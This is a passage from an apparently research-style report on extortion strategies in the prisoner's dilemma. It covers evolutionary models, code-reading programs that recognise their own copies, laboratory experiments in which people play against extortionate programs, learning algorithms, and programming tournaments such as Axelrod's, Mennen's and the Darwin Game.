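How players revise their strategies also matters when they meet only their neighbours on a network. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Defection and extortion as unexpected catalysts of unconditional cooperation in structured populations*, compared two revision rules using the same five strategies as Hilbe and colleagues. When players copied a neighbour, extortion and unconditional cooperation always died out. When players instead chose a strategy based on how well it would do against their current neighbours, all five strategies could coexist, provided the temptation to defect was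 large enough or some players had many more neighbours than others. A likely reason is that a player next to an extortioner gains by cooperating, but can't learn to cooperate by copying the extortioner.

### Generous strategies

Stewart (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, written with Joshua Plotkin, examined generous strategies, which bear the larger share of any shortfall from mutual cooperation. With χ = 3 in the donation game, a generous player enforces

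s_X − 2 = 3(s_Y − 2).

A reactive strategy can do this by always cooperating after the opponent cooperates and cooperating 40 per cent of the time after the opponent defects. Two generous players get 2 each, because their lines cross at the mutual cooperation payoffs.

Against the reactive extortioner, the generous player cooperates in 62.5 per cent of rounds and the extortioner in 37.5 per cent. The extortioner wins, averaging 1.5 to the generous player's 0.5, and these payoffs satisfy the linear relation that each strategy enforces. Yet in a large population the generous strategy replaces extortion whatever their shares, because it earns more against both types of opponent, getting 0.5 rather than 0 against extortioners and 2 rather than 1.5 against generous players.

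Stewart and Plotkin found that, in all but the smallest populations, generous strategies resist replacement by any other strategy and can replace any non-cooperative zero-determinant strategy. When any strategy for the repeated game could evolve, selection still favoured generous strategies disproportionately, and in some conditions they outperformed win-stay, lose-shift. Hilbe and colleagues found that selection in large populations doesn't favour zero-determinant strategies as a whole. The two results are compatible because generous strategies are only a small subset of zero-determinant strategies, and Hilbe and colleagues note that some strategies in the larger set do well.

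The fair program is the one-shot version of a generous strategy. With ε = 0.4, it cooperates outright as often as the extortion program at χ = 3 defects outright, which gives the same line as the generous player above. With ε = 0.05, it is barely generous, because its shortfall from mutual cooperation is only 1.11 times its opponent's.

### A population of one-shot programs

These results suggest how the extortion program would do in a population, but we can calculate the payoffs directly. Suppose programs meet at random and play once. The table gives the payoff to the program named on the left, with χ = 3 and ε close to 0.

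| | Against extortion | Against fair | Against a cooperator | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Extortion program** | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| **Fair program** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 0.8 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| **Unconditional defector** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Unconditional cooperators can invade a population of extortion programs, because a cooperator gets 0.8 against an extortion program, while extortion programs get 0 against each other. The extortion program can also invade a population of unconditional cooperators, because it gets 2.4 against them, while they get 2 against each other. Each does better than the other when it is rare, so the two can coexist. If extortion programs make up a share e of the population, they average 2.4(1 − e) and cooperators average 0.8e + 2(1 − e). The two averages are equal when e is one third. Every program then averages 1.6, compared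 with 2 if all of them cooperated.

This mixture is stable as long as it contains only these two programs. If the extortion program's share rises above one third, it earns less than the cooperators and its share falls again. But an extortion program with a higher χ can enter. At χ = 5, it gets 2.5 from each cooperator and averages 1.67 in the mixture, so it displaces the program with χ = 3. The population then settles at half extortion programs and half cooperators, with an average payoff of only 1.25.

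Defectors do even better, averaging 2 in the original mixture. They never earn less than extortion programs and earn more whenever cooperators are present, so they gradually replace the extortion programs. Cooperators lose 1 to each defector and gain only 0.8 from each extortion program, so when cooperators are rare, they can recover only if extortion programs outnumber defectors by more than five to four. Eventually the cooperators disappear and everyone gets 0.

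Hilbe and colleagues give the ratio of extortioners to cooperators as c(χ − 1) to (b + c), which is also one to two here. They say that each of the other three strategies in their model (permanent defection, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift) can invade the mixture. As just shown, permanent defection can invade it. Win-stay, lose-shift can too if players occasionally make mistakes. After a mistake, it exploits unconditional cooperators until another mistake stops it, so its average payoff is 2.5 against them and 1.77 in the mixture.

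But tit-for-tat can't invade. It gets 0 from the extortioners and 2 from the cooperators, so it averages 1.33, below 1.6. Changing χ, b or c wouldn't help, because an unconditional cooperator earns as much as tit-for-tat from other cooperators and more from extortioners. The fair program can't invade the mixture either. Hilbe and colleagues seem to have made a slip about tit-for-tat, but they are right that it can invade a mixture of extortioners and defectors, where everyone gets 0 until two tit-for-tat players meet.

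A population of fair programs is safe from both extortion and defection, since either would get 0 while the fair programs get 2. But unconditional cooperators do exactly as well as fair programs in such a population, so their share can grow by chance. A defector can enter once cooperators exceed two thirds of the population, and an extortion program can enter once they exceed five sixths. Fair programs therefore protect the population from both if they make up more than a third of it.

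With ε = 0.05, the fair program can also recover after cooperation has collapsed. A lone fair program loses 0.05 to a defector but gets 0.09 from an extortion program. In a population of only defectors and extortion programs, it therefore earns more than they do if extortion programs make up more than 35 per cent. The extortion program thus helps the fair program replace defectors, much as extortioners help the win-stay, lose-shift strategy in the repeated game.

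### Extortion programs that recognise their copies

An extortion program would be much more stable if it spared its own kind. Adami and Hintze made this suggestion for repeated games, where players could recognise each other by a visible tag, or by their moves if their memories were long enough. A program can compare source code:

```
ExtortOthers(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to this code, return Cooperate
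    with probability 0.4, return Defect
    otherwise, return opponent(ExtortOthers)
```

Two copies of this program get 2 each, while any other program gets at most 0.8 against it, because the three-to-one ratio still applies. A population of these programs therefore passes Maynard Smith's test against every newcomer, which the ordinary extortion program fails. The program also takes over a population of unconditional cooperators completely, because it earns more than they do both when it is rare (2.4 to 2) and when it is common (2 to 0.8).

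Adami and Hintze likewise found that recognition can make a zero-determinant strategy stable, but their strategy could spread only if it was common enough to begin with. They gave an equalizer a tag so that it cooperated with its own kind, for a payoff of 3 each, and played as an equalizer against everyone else. To spread among permanent defectors, it had to make up more than 20 per cent of the population at the start. If its rivals could also recognise and cooperate with each other while defecting against it, it had to make up more than 69 per cent.

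ExtortOthers needs a smaller starting share of the population than Adami and Hintze's equalizer because it gives defectors nothing. The equalizer gives defectors an average of 2 and gets only 0.75 back. ExtortOthers gets 0 from defectors and 2 from its copies, so even a few copies can spread among defectors. Against fair programs, it needs more than half the population, since each kind gets 2 from its own members and 0 from the other.

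This stability comes from the recognition test, not from extortion. Tennenholtz's original program, which defects against everything except its copies, resists newcomers even more strongly. It also scores 3 against unconditional cooperators, while ExtortOthers scores 2.4. Extortion scores higher than defection only against programs that cooperate because they get something in return, such as Yield, the proof-based program that accepts a 60 per cent rate of cooperation.

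### Whether the recognition would last

Adami and Hintze expected any advantage from recognition to be short-lived. Opponents could imitate the tag, and the players who relied on it would have to agree on a new one. Opponents could also evolve longer memories, or behave just enough like the extortioners to be spared while exploiting them. Adami and Hintze compared this process to an arms race between hosts and parasites.

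This kind of imitation is impossible when a program tests whether its opponent's whole code is identical to its own. An opponent that passes has the same code, so it also cooperates with its copies. If the program checked only part of the code, such as a name or a comment, an opponent could include that part and then defect.

But exact comparison is as fragile here as in Tennenholtz's program. Suppose one program in ten contains a harmless edit, each in a different place. The intact copies then average 1.8 instead of 2, and the altered ones score 0 against everyone. Selection removes the altered programs, which protects the original but also prevents it from improving. A better version could spread only if more than half the population switched to it at once, because each version gets 2 from its own copies and 0 from the other's.

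Opponents can also use the same test against the group. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) includes "troll" programs that defect against one exact program and cooperate with everyone else. A troll aimed at ExtortOthers would give it 0 instead of 2.4. A single extortioner could escape by adding a space to its code, but would then no longer recognise its former copies.

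A victim's simplest response is to copy the whole program. Someone who gets 0.8 by cooperating with ExtortOthers can submit ExtortOthers instead and get 2. The victim has to know the exact text in advance, which may not be possible when two strangers submit simultaneously and play only once. But evolutionary models in which players imitate successful strategies assume that players can copy each other's strategies. In such a population everyone soon runs the same code and gets 2, and nobody is left to extort. Adami and Hintze were right that the extortioners' advantage would be temporary, but programs that check for code equality can keep recognizing their copies after that advantage is gone.

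To stay distinct from their victims, extortioners would need something that victims can't copy. A secret marker in the code wouldn't be enough, because victims would copy it with the rest. A fixed role would work. If a program extorts when it plays for a buyer and yields when it plays for a seller, a seller who copies it gains nothing. The population then consists of two groups, as in the host and symbiont model.

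### Evolution among transparent programs

Duclaux and colleagues studied evolution among programs that read each other's code, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 as the donation game here. Their main library has eight programs. Four are unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, the basic proof-based program with a limit on proof length, and TitForTatBot, which runs its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copies the result. The other four cooperate or defect according to similar simulations or proofs. The researchers proved the outcomes of the pairings and had a computer check the proofs, although two pairings depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

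The library has equilibria with full cooperation, with mutual defection, and with a mixture in which both players cooperate 11 times out of 18. To see which of these evolution would reach, Duclaux and colleagues ran the replicator equations from 1,000 random starting populations. All 1,000 runs ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, the survivors were the unconditional cooperator, TitForTatBot and the proof-based program. The proof-based program survived in every run, and it stabilizes the population because no program in the library scores higher against it than it scores against itself.

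The result held up fairly well when the assumptions changed. Resolving the two uncertain pairings the other way reduced full cooperation to 95.9 per cent of runs. Adding two trolls reduced it to 97.5 per cent, because one cooperates with defectors but not with the proof-based program, which helps defectors survive. When two more proof-based programs were added alongside the trolls, all runs again reached full cooperation.

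They also varied how much the programs knew about each other. Each program received an imperfect signal of its opponent's identity and cooperated if it was confident enough that it faced a program it would cooperate with. When programs required 80 per cent confidence, no population cooperated fully if the signal removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent, but every population did at 48 per cent. This sharp threshold depends on how the uncertain pairings are resolved. Programs that required certainty cooperated only when the code was fully visible.

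None of this tests extortion, because the programs don't randomise. A program in this library can get a payoff of 3 against an unconditional cooperator, but it can't hold its gains at three times its opponent's.

If the extortion program entered one of the fully cooperative populations, its calculated payoffs would be 2.4 against the unconditional cooperator and 0 against the proof-based program. TitForTatBot runs the extortion program against an unconditional cooperator, finds that it cooperates 60 per cent of the time, and cooperates at the same rate. The extortion program then cooperates 36 per cent of the time in return and gets 1.44.

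Among the fully cooperative equilibria that Duclaux and colleagues found, the most favourable for extortion has two thirds unconditional cooperators, two ninths TitForTatBot and one ninth proof-based programs. In that population, the extortion program would average 1.92, while the others get 2. A higher χ would raise its average to 1.98 at most. An extortion program therefore couldn't spread from small numbers in any of these populations, though the margin is narrow. It might do better in a starting population that still included the programs that are easier to exploit.

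## How people and learning algorithms respond to extortion

People in laboratory experiments have to decide whether an unfair share is worth accepting, a decision the evolutionary models left out. Two research teams paid students to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against an extortionate computer program. In most conditions, the students cooperated much less than would have earned them the most money.

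### Sixty rounds against an unknown opponent

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 first-year biology students in Kiel and Hamburg play 60 rounds each. The payoffs were 50, 30, 10 and 0 euro cents, which match Press and Dyson's 5, 3, 1 and 0 at ten cents a point. Each student faced one of four programs. The strongly extortionate program opened with defection and then played (9/13, 0, 7/13, 0), which enforces an extortion factor of 3. A milder version enforced a factor of 1.5. The two generous programs used the same factors, measured from the payoff for mutual cooperation.

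The students did not know that they were playing against a program or how long the game would last. According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses the data, they learned only that they were "matched with an opponent with whom they will interact for many rounds".

The strongly extortionate program averaged 1.92 points a round. Its opponents averaged about 1.28, judging by their total earnings, so the gains over mutual defection were roughly in the intended ratio. The strongly generous program earned more than the extortionate one, averaging 2.37 points, and its opponents averaged 2.80. The mildly extortionate program averaged 2.08 and the mildly generous one 2.35. Overall, the generous programs earned 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones.

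The difference came from how often the students cooperated, which was 34.2 per cent of the time with extortionate programs and 67.7 per cent with generous ones. With generous programs, cooperation rose from 53 per cent in the first ten rounds to 76 per cent in the last ten. With extortionate programs it rose from 30 to 40 per cent, an increase that could easily have been due to chance. A third of the students facing extortion didn't cooperate at all in the last ten rounds.

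Students lost money by cooperating less. When a student's cooperation rate was ten percentage points lower, the strongly extortionate program lost about 0.29 points a round and the student lost 0.11. Hilbe and colleagues regard withholding cooperation in this way as a form of costly punishment.

### Why the students held back

Sixty rounds were probably enough to discover that cooperation raised a player's score, because students learned to cooperate with the generous programs, which were just as random as the extortionate ones. The reward for cooperating was also no smaller under extortion. Switching from constant defection to constant cooperation raises a player's average from 1 to 1.91 against the strongly extortionate program, and from 2.23 to 3 against the strongly generous one. Hilbe and colleagues therefore think that concern for fairness played a large part, and more than half of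 the students said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions.

Much of what looks like punishment may be ordinary reciprocity, since extortionate programs defect more and people tend to respond to defection by defecting. The students cooperated 81.1 per cent of the time after their opponent had cooperated and 22.0 per cent of the time after it had defected. In a long match, a player who followed exactly these two rates and had no opinion about fairness would cooperate about 37 per cent of the time with the extortionate programs and 63 per cent with the generous ones. This is close to what the students did, though some agreement is inevitable because the two rates come from the same students.

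The two motives would lead to different programs. Someone who objects to an unequal split might write code that checks for one and rejects it. A reciprocator might write something like the fair program, which resists extortion without checking for it.

### Knowing that the opponent is a program

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, suspected that the students in the German experiment had lacked time and information. They ran the two strong programs again with 256 students at Zhejiang University, in eight groups of 32. Half the students played about 60 rounds and half about 500. They told half the students that they would play a fixed computer program, and the other half only that they would play a fixed opponent. The table shows which kind of program scored higher.

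| | Told that the opponent was a program | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| **60 rounds** | No significant difference | Generosity |
| **500 rounds** | Extortion | Generosity |

In the one condition that favoured extortion, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 and the generous program 2.26. The linear relation that each program enforces between the two players' scores implies that the students averaged about 1.65 against the extortionate program and 2.75 against the generous one. The students cooperated at similar rates, 68.4 per cent against extortion and 64.5 per cent against generosity. Against extortion, their cooperation rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100.

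Even so, the extortionate program's average was slightly below the 3 points that mutual cooperation would have earned. The program exceeded that level only late in the game, averaging 3.13 points over the last 60 rounds. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) had called an earlier version of this work *Extortion outperforms generosity in iterated Prisoners' Dilemma*, but the later title's "can outperform" fits the results better.

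The donation game gives a rough idea of how much cooperation an extortioner can lose before generosity would earn more. With χ = 3, extortion earns 2.4y when the opponent cooperates with probability y, and the equally strong generous strategy earns 2.4y − 0.4. Extortion therefore earns more unless it reduces the opponent's cooperation by more than about 17 percentage points. The German students cooperated 33 points less with extortion than with generosity, while the Chinese students who played 500 rounds and knew they faced a program cooperated 4 points more.

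Playing longer did not by itself make people cooperate more with an extortionate opponent. Students who played 500 rounds without knowing that their opponent was a program cooperated less with the extortionate program as the game went on. This counts against the idea that people resist extortion only until they have had time to learn.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the information mattered because people demand less fairness from a machine than from another person. The students may also have seen no point in trying to discipline a fixed program. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and they have different implications for programs with visible code. If people yield because punishment is useless, they should yield to any program that plainly never changes. But if they yield because a machine has no intentions, they may still resist a program that another person wrote to take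 the larger share.

### People who extort each other

*Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (Becks and Milinski, 2019) tested human players against each other. In the experiment, 102 students in Kiel played in pairs for 49 rounds, with the same payoffs as the earlier German study. In some pairs, one randomly chosen player would receive an extra €10 for finishing at least 10 per cent ahead. In others, either player could win this bonus, and the rest had no bonus. The students knew about the bonus but not the number of rounds.

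Players cooperated 55 per cent of the time without the €10 bonus and 35 per cent with it. Their average payoff fell from 2.31 points a round to about 1.9. With the bonus, some players behaved like extortioners, and their partners resisted by defecting. The extortioners still returned cooperation no more often in the last 19 rounds than in the first 30. They earned less from the game than players in the generous pairs without a bonus, and earned more overall only when the bonus was included.

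That bonus was larger than the roughly €9.30 that an average player in these groups earned from all 49 rounds, so it changed the game considerably. Becks and Milinski also selected extortioners partly by whether those players finished 10 per cent ahead, and they acknowledge that this play was not extortion in Press and Dyson's strict sense. Their evidence is about people who insist on an unequal share, whether or not they enforce a ratio.

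Power over the partner can take the place of a bonus. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, extortion paid when the stronger player could have the weaker one replaced. Stronger players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents a round and their partners 16.1, while stronger players who didn't extort averaged 22.1. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people attempted extortion in several settings but succeeded only where extortionate strategies were part of a Nash equilibrium. In the other settings, their attempts destroyed cooperation. Both extortion and an equal split can be part of an equilibrium in a program game, so this result doesn't settle which one people would reach.

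### An opponent who only climbs

Press and Dyson's simulated player always came to cooperate fully, but it took no account of fairness or of the possibility that its opponent might change strategy.

The donation game shows why such a player gives in. Against the reactive extortioner with χ = 3, each extra act of cooperation immediately lowers Y's payoff by 1 but raises the chance that X cooperates in the next round by 0.6, which adds 1.8 to Y's expected payoff. Y gains 0.8 overall, however often he already cooperates, so each small increase in cooperation raises his payoff until he cooperates fully.

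But this works only if Y learns by connecting a move with its consequence one round later. A learner that judges each move by the payoff in the same round registers only the loss of 1 from cooperating, so it learns to defect. To learn cooperation, it must give the next round's payoff at least 5/9 of the weight it gives the present one. This minimum rises with greedier extortion because X returns cooperation less often. At χ = 5, X returns it only half the time, and the minimum is 2/3.

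### Unbending strategies

The roles can also be reversed, with Y's strategy fixed and the extortioner adapting. Chen and Fu (2022), in *Outlearning Extortioners by Fair-minded Unbending Strategies*, looked for strategies they call unbending. Against such a strategy, the extortioner's payoff falls whenever she demands more by raising χ, and doesn't depend on φ, which sets how readily she switches between cooperation and defection. To maximise her own payoff, she should then lower χ towards 1.

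Generous zero-determinant strategies have this property. Suppose Y generously enforces 2 − s_Y = 3(2 − s_X) in the donation game, while X enforces s_X = χs_Y. Both equations must hold, which gives

s_X = 4χ/(3χ − 1).

This falls as χ rises, whereas X's payoff against an unconditional cooperator rises:

| χ | X against an unconditional cooperator | X against the generous player | The generous player |
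|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.43 | 0.29 |

Y lowers his own payoff by resisting. When X chooses χ = 3 instead of 1, she loses 0.5 and he loses 1.5. He gets 0.5, but would have got 0.8 if he had always cooperated. Giving up that 0.3 is worthwhile only if X notices her loss and responds to it.

Tit-for-tat punishes extortion much more severely, since an extortioner with any χ above 1 gets 0 against it. But an extortioner who experiments with small changes gets no sign that lowering χ helps, because she still gets 0 when she moves from χ = 3 to χ = 2.9. Against the generous player, every small reduction in χ raises her payoff slightly.

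Chen and Fu also identify an unbending strategy that is not zero-determinant, PSO Gambler, which a search algorithm had optimised for the game with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, never after exploiting its opponent, and sometimes after the other two outcomes. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) reports that PSO Gambler's long-run share of a population stayed almost constant as the extortioners' χ increased.

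Win-stay, lose-shift is unbending only if one player's cooperation with a defector leaves the pair worse off in total than mutual defection. The donation game doesn't meet this condition, but Chen and Fu give an example that does, with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3. In that game, an extortioner with χ = 3 averages −0.52 against win-stay, lose-shift, which averages −0.17. She still enforces the three-to-one ratio, but because both payoffs are negative, she loses three times as much as her opponent.

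An extortioner might respond to an unbending player by switching from extortion to something worse. Chen and Fu therefore let a self-interested player adjust both probabilities of a reactive strategy in a donation game with b = 4 and c = 1. Against zero-determinant unbending players, the learner always ended up cooperating whenever its opponent had just cooperated. Against some other unbending players, including strategies of PSO Gambler's type, it could end up always defecting, depending on its initial strategy.

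### A program that learns to control the payoffs

Press and Dyson's extortioner uses a strategy calculated in advance from the payoff table. In *Unilateral incentive alignment in two-agent stochastic games*, McAvoy, Sehwag and colleagues (2025) showed that a learning program can discover such a strategy through play. Their program, which they call an enforcer, mostly aims for equal payoffs.

The method corrects imbalances in later rounds. In the donation game, each time Y cooperates, X gains 3 and Y loses 1, which puts X ahead by 4. X can cancel this lead by cooperating in the next round. The enforcer uses one neural network to choose its moves and another to estimate the corrections, and adjusts both to reduce the remaining error. The method also works in games whose payoffs change from round to round, where a correction may have to be delayed.

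McAvoy and colleagues trained the enforcer against 100 random opponents in succession, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. At first, its opponents could produce a wide range of payoff pairs. By the end, the possible pairs lay close to a line from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so the enforcer had learned something close to tit-for-tat.

They then paired an untrained enforcer with a selfish learner in a harder game, in which many rounds with no payoffs separated the rounds that counted. Over 100 runs, both players' payoffs rose on average. Some pairs quickly reached mutual cooperation, but others remained stuck at low payoffs because the selfish learner failed to find cooperation, even though the enforcer had made it the learner's best reply. Press and Dyson's simulated player never got stuck this way, which suggests that their result depends partly on how the opponent learns.

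The same method can target other linear relations, so someone could try to train an extortioner with it. McAvoy and colleagues tested equal and generous targets. They prefer fairness partly because two extortioners end up defecting against each other.

### When the response must be ready in advance

A student facing extortion for 500 rounds can try cooperating, see what happens and change her mind, but someone writing a program for a one-shot game has to settle its response in advance. The closest experimental equivalent would be to have people write down a complete strategy before the first round, for use against opponents they haven't seen. None of these experiments did that, so we can't infer from their cooperation rates what share of people would submit a program that gives in to extortion.

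Learning matters again if players meet in many separate games and revise their programs in between. In one respect, the extortion program is easier to learn from than a repeated-game extortioner, because it returns cooperation within the same play, so even a learner that looks only at immediate payoffs can discover that cooperation is worthwhile.

But the results vary a lot from one play to the next. At χ = 3, a program that always cooperates gets 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4, for an expected average of 0.8. Its author would need about 14 plays before that average was two standard errors above the 0 she could get by defecting. An author who gives up after a few bad results may never learn to yield.

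Player 1 can learn too. If player 2 keeps submitting a fair program with ε = 0.4, player 1's extortion program gets 1.5 at χ = 3 and 1.6 at χ = 2, the same as the extortioner got against the generous player in the table above. After enough plays, player 1 could work out that he earns more by asking for less.

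## Tournaments with hidden and with visible code

Unlike the students in the experiments, people who enter a programming tournament have to decide their whole strategy in advance. An organiser plays the programs against each other and adds up their points. In most tournaments, a program can use only its opponent's past moves to choose its own, but in a few it can also read the opponent's code.

### Extortioners among hidden programs

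The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the best-known tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma around 1980, and tit-for-tat won both. Stewart and Plotkin ran a similar tournament in 2012 with 19 strategies, including several zero-determinant ones. Their extortioner, Extort-2, plays (8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0). With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this keeps its gain over the mutual-defection payoff at twice its opponent's. Against an unconditional cooperator, it averages 3.5 and the cooperator 2.25. Extort-2 won many matches but came second to last on points.

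Knight, Harper and colleagues (2019), in *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reran that tournament and then held a much larger one. It had 204 strategies from a public software library, and the ranking depended on the average score per round. A few of the results show how little winning matches had to do with it:

| Strategy | Rank | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
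|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvolvedLookerUp (trained by computer) | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| Generous zero-determinant strategy | 31 | 2.72 | 0% | 8% |
| Tit-for-tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Extort-2 | 200 | 1.82 | 85% | 65% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

Two greedier extortioners came 201st and 202nd. Extort-2 scored barely more than a program that always defects, because most of its opponents didn't give in and it spent about two thirds of its rounds in mutual defection.

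An extortioner can finish last even if it wins every match. Suppose one extortioner with χ = 3 enters a donation-game tournament with ten generous players that enforce the same factor. It beats each of them by 1.5 to 0.5 and totals 15. Each generous player gets only 0.5 from the extortioner but 2 from each of the other nine, and totals 18.5. The extortioner would outscore the generous players only if it faced fewer than three of them.

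### Measuring extortionate play

Press and Dyson's definition of extortion requires a strategy specified by four exact probabilities, and many programs in the library aren't defined that way. Some remember several rounds and some contain neural networks. Knight and colleagues therefore measured extortion from the record of a match. They counted how often a player cooperated after each of the four outcomes and found the closest strategy to those four frequencies that satisfies the extortion equations. The fit gives the best-fitting χ and the sum of squared errors, which is the squared distance between the observed frequencies and the fitted strategy. A small error together with a χ above 1 suggests extortion.

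In one example, Extort-2 played 20 rounds against a program that alternates between cooperation and defection. Extort-2 happened to cooperate both times after cc, once in five times after cd, three times in eight after dc and never after dd. These frequencies don't satisfy the equations exactly, but fitting them gives a χ of 1.94 and an error of 0.04, so even a short match can give an estimate close to the true value of 2.

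The error means little without χ. A program that always defects has an error of 0.06, but its best-fitting χ is about −2.9, so it isn't extorting its opponents.

The measure is less reliable when both players cooperate throughout a match. Only one of the four outcomes occurs, so Knight and colleagues fill in the frequencies missing for the other three with the player's overall rate of cooperation. Any such player therefore looks like an unconditional cooperator, with an error of 1.24, whatever it would have done after a defection. Tit-for-tat fits the equations perfectly with χ = 1, but its average error in the tournament was 0.77, presumably because so many of its matches consisted of mutual cooperation.

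The highest-scoring strategies had large errors against each other and smaller ones against weak strategies. Knight and colleagues conclude that these strategies cooperated with strong opponents and extorted weak ones, as Adami and Hintze had suggested a strategy with a longer memory might do. The large errors show that the highest-scoring strategies cooperated with each other. The smaller errors show only that their play against weak strategies resembled extortion, not that they held any opponent to a fixed ratio.

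Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had produced the leading strategies with search algorithms that rewarded a high total score against more than 170 opponents. Nobody designed them to extort. The strategies then competed against a library that had grown out of that training set, so they had already been trained against many of their rivals. A long memory seems to have helped little, since the version of PSO Gambler that remembers only one round came fourth with 2.91 points, 0.04 behind the winner.

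Knight and colleagues also fed the tournament scores into the replicator equations, and only high-ranking strategies survived. A larger tournament had a similar outcome. *A new preprint* (2025), a blog post about a study of Axelrod's second tournament, reports that the researchers entered every strategy in the library, which by then held more than 250. Tit-for-tat didn't win. The best entry from Axelrod's tournament came 16th, and researchers had used computers to train nearly all of the fifteen strategies above it.

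### A single round with readable code

In 2013 Alex Mennen, a member of the forum LessWrong, organised a tournament that was close to the one-shot game in this report. Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return cooperation or defection. Each program played every other program once, but not itself. A program that crashed or ran out of time got the payoff for cooperating, and its opponent got the payoff for facing a defector, so nobody could gain by failing to answer or by making an opponent fail.

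In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, Mennen (2013) reported 21 entries. Margaret Sy won with 39 points, followed by rpglover64 with 38 and THE BLACK KNIGHT with 36. All three submitted programs that ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. Sy's program defected 80 per cent of the time.

The order at the top was mostly luck. Three entrants submitted identical unconditional cooperators, which scored 24, 26 and 28, so chance alone produced a gap four times the winner's margin. When a commenter ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, Quinn's program came first with 37.1, selbram's second with 36.2 and Sy's third with 35.0.

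The new leaders defected almost all the time. Quinn's program cooperated with the three unconditional cooperators and otherwise waited nine seconds before defecting, so that an opponent that ran it twice would run out of time. Selbram wrote his program to copy opponents that could simulate it properly. He expected to meet many of these, but his program defected against everyone.

Defection did well because so many entries cooperated without good reason. The last-placed program searched its opponent's text for particular words and cooperated with selbram's because it contained the word "quine". One entrant submitted an unconditional cooperator partly because he expected others to reward it, and partly because he didn't know Scheme well enough to write anything more complicated. The people who wrote sophisticated programs had mostly prepared for each other's programs. BloodyShrimp, for example,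 tried to catch programs that altered their own text between simulations, so that his program could get them to cooperate and then defect against them.

No entrant described a program that demanded an unequal split, so the tournament didn't test extortion. The extortion program would probably have done badly, because it outscores constant defection only against programs that cooperate in return for cooperation, and this tournament had few of them.

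One entrant wrote his program to recognise copies of itself. This feature was useless under these rules because programs didn't play themselves, but he invited future entrants to include the word "LightninRoy" in their code so that his program would recognise them.

*Announcing the 2014 program equilibrium iterated PD tournament* (2014) introduced a follow-up contest whose rules prevented this kind of recognition. Eleven programs played repeated matches and could simulate their opponents but not read their code. A commenter objected that this made it impossible for a group of programs to cooperate only with each other, and the organiser conceded that the format was probably not really program equilibrium.

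### Rewarding only those who can retaliate

The prediction-market site Manifold later hosted a contest, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, that combined readable code with repeated play. Entrants wrote JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters, which could read and run their opponents' code and use the history of the match. Each match lasted between 1 and 100 rounds. Players scored 2 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector scored 3 and the cooperator 0. Of 62 submissions, 42 passed checks for errors, slow code and attempts to interfere with the tournament.

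A program would have scored 84 if everyone had always cooperated. Only one program, entered by a player called Multicore, did better, with 85.5. Tit-for-tat scored 66, constant defection 57, and unconditional cooperation 42, the lowest score.

Multicore's program simulated what its opponent would do now and how it would respond to two defections in a row. If the opponent was about to cooperate but would answer both defections with defection, the program played tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it defected. It made an exception when playing itself, which it recognised by its entry number.

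This is selective exploitation rather than extortion, because an extortioner has to leave its opponent better off cooperating than defecting. Here, an opponent that could retaliate got an equal share, and one that always cooperated got 0, less than it would have got by defecting. With these payoffs, an extortion program with χ = 3 would cooperate 5/7 of the time with an opponent that always cooperated, giving the opponent 1.43 and itself 2.29. No entry on the page used a strategy of this kind.

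Some very unequal results came from "shills", programs that cooperated only with particular entry numbers and defected against everyone else. Four shills helped Multicore, who said he hadn't arranged them, and the runner-up, Benjamin Cosman, was helped by two of his own. Removing the shills' points would not have changed the order of the top five. Spectators and entrants could bet on the winner. Filan, who came third without any shills, realised afterwards that the best plan was to submit several programs that helped one favourite and then bet on it. The organiser of Manifold's second contest asked players not to make secret deals, though their programs could still recognise and favour each other.

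A shill's author gives up points on purpose, so these results are not evidence that a program can make an unwilling opponent accept less. They do show that when programs can recognize each other by name or number, one person can submit several entries and gain at the expense of the other entrants.

### Greedy demands in the Darwin Game

The clearest demands for an unequal share appeared in *The Darwin Game* (2020), a tournament that used a different game. The LessWrong user lsusr organised it, based on an earlier tournament that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had described. In each turn, both players name a whole number from 0 to 5. Each gets the number they named if the two add up to 5 or less, and otherwise neither gets anything. Two players can share equally by alternating, with one naming 2 while the other names 3, so that each averages 2.5 per turn.

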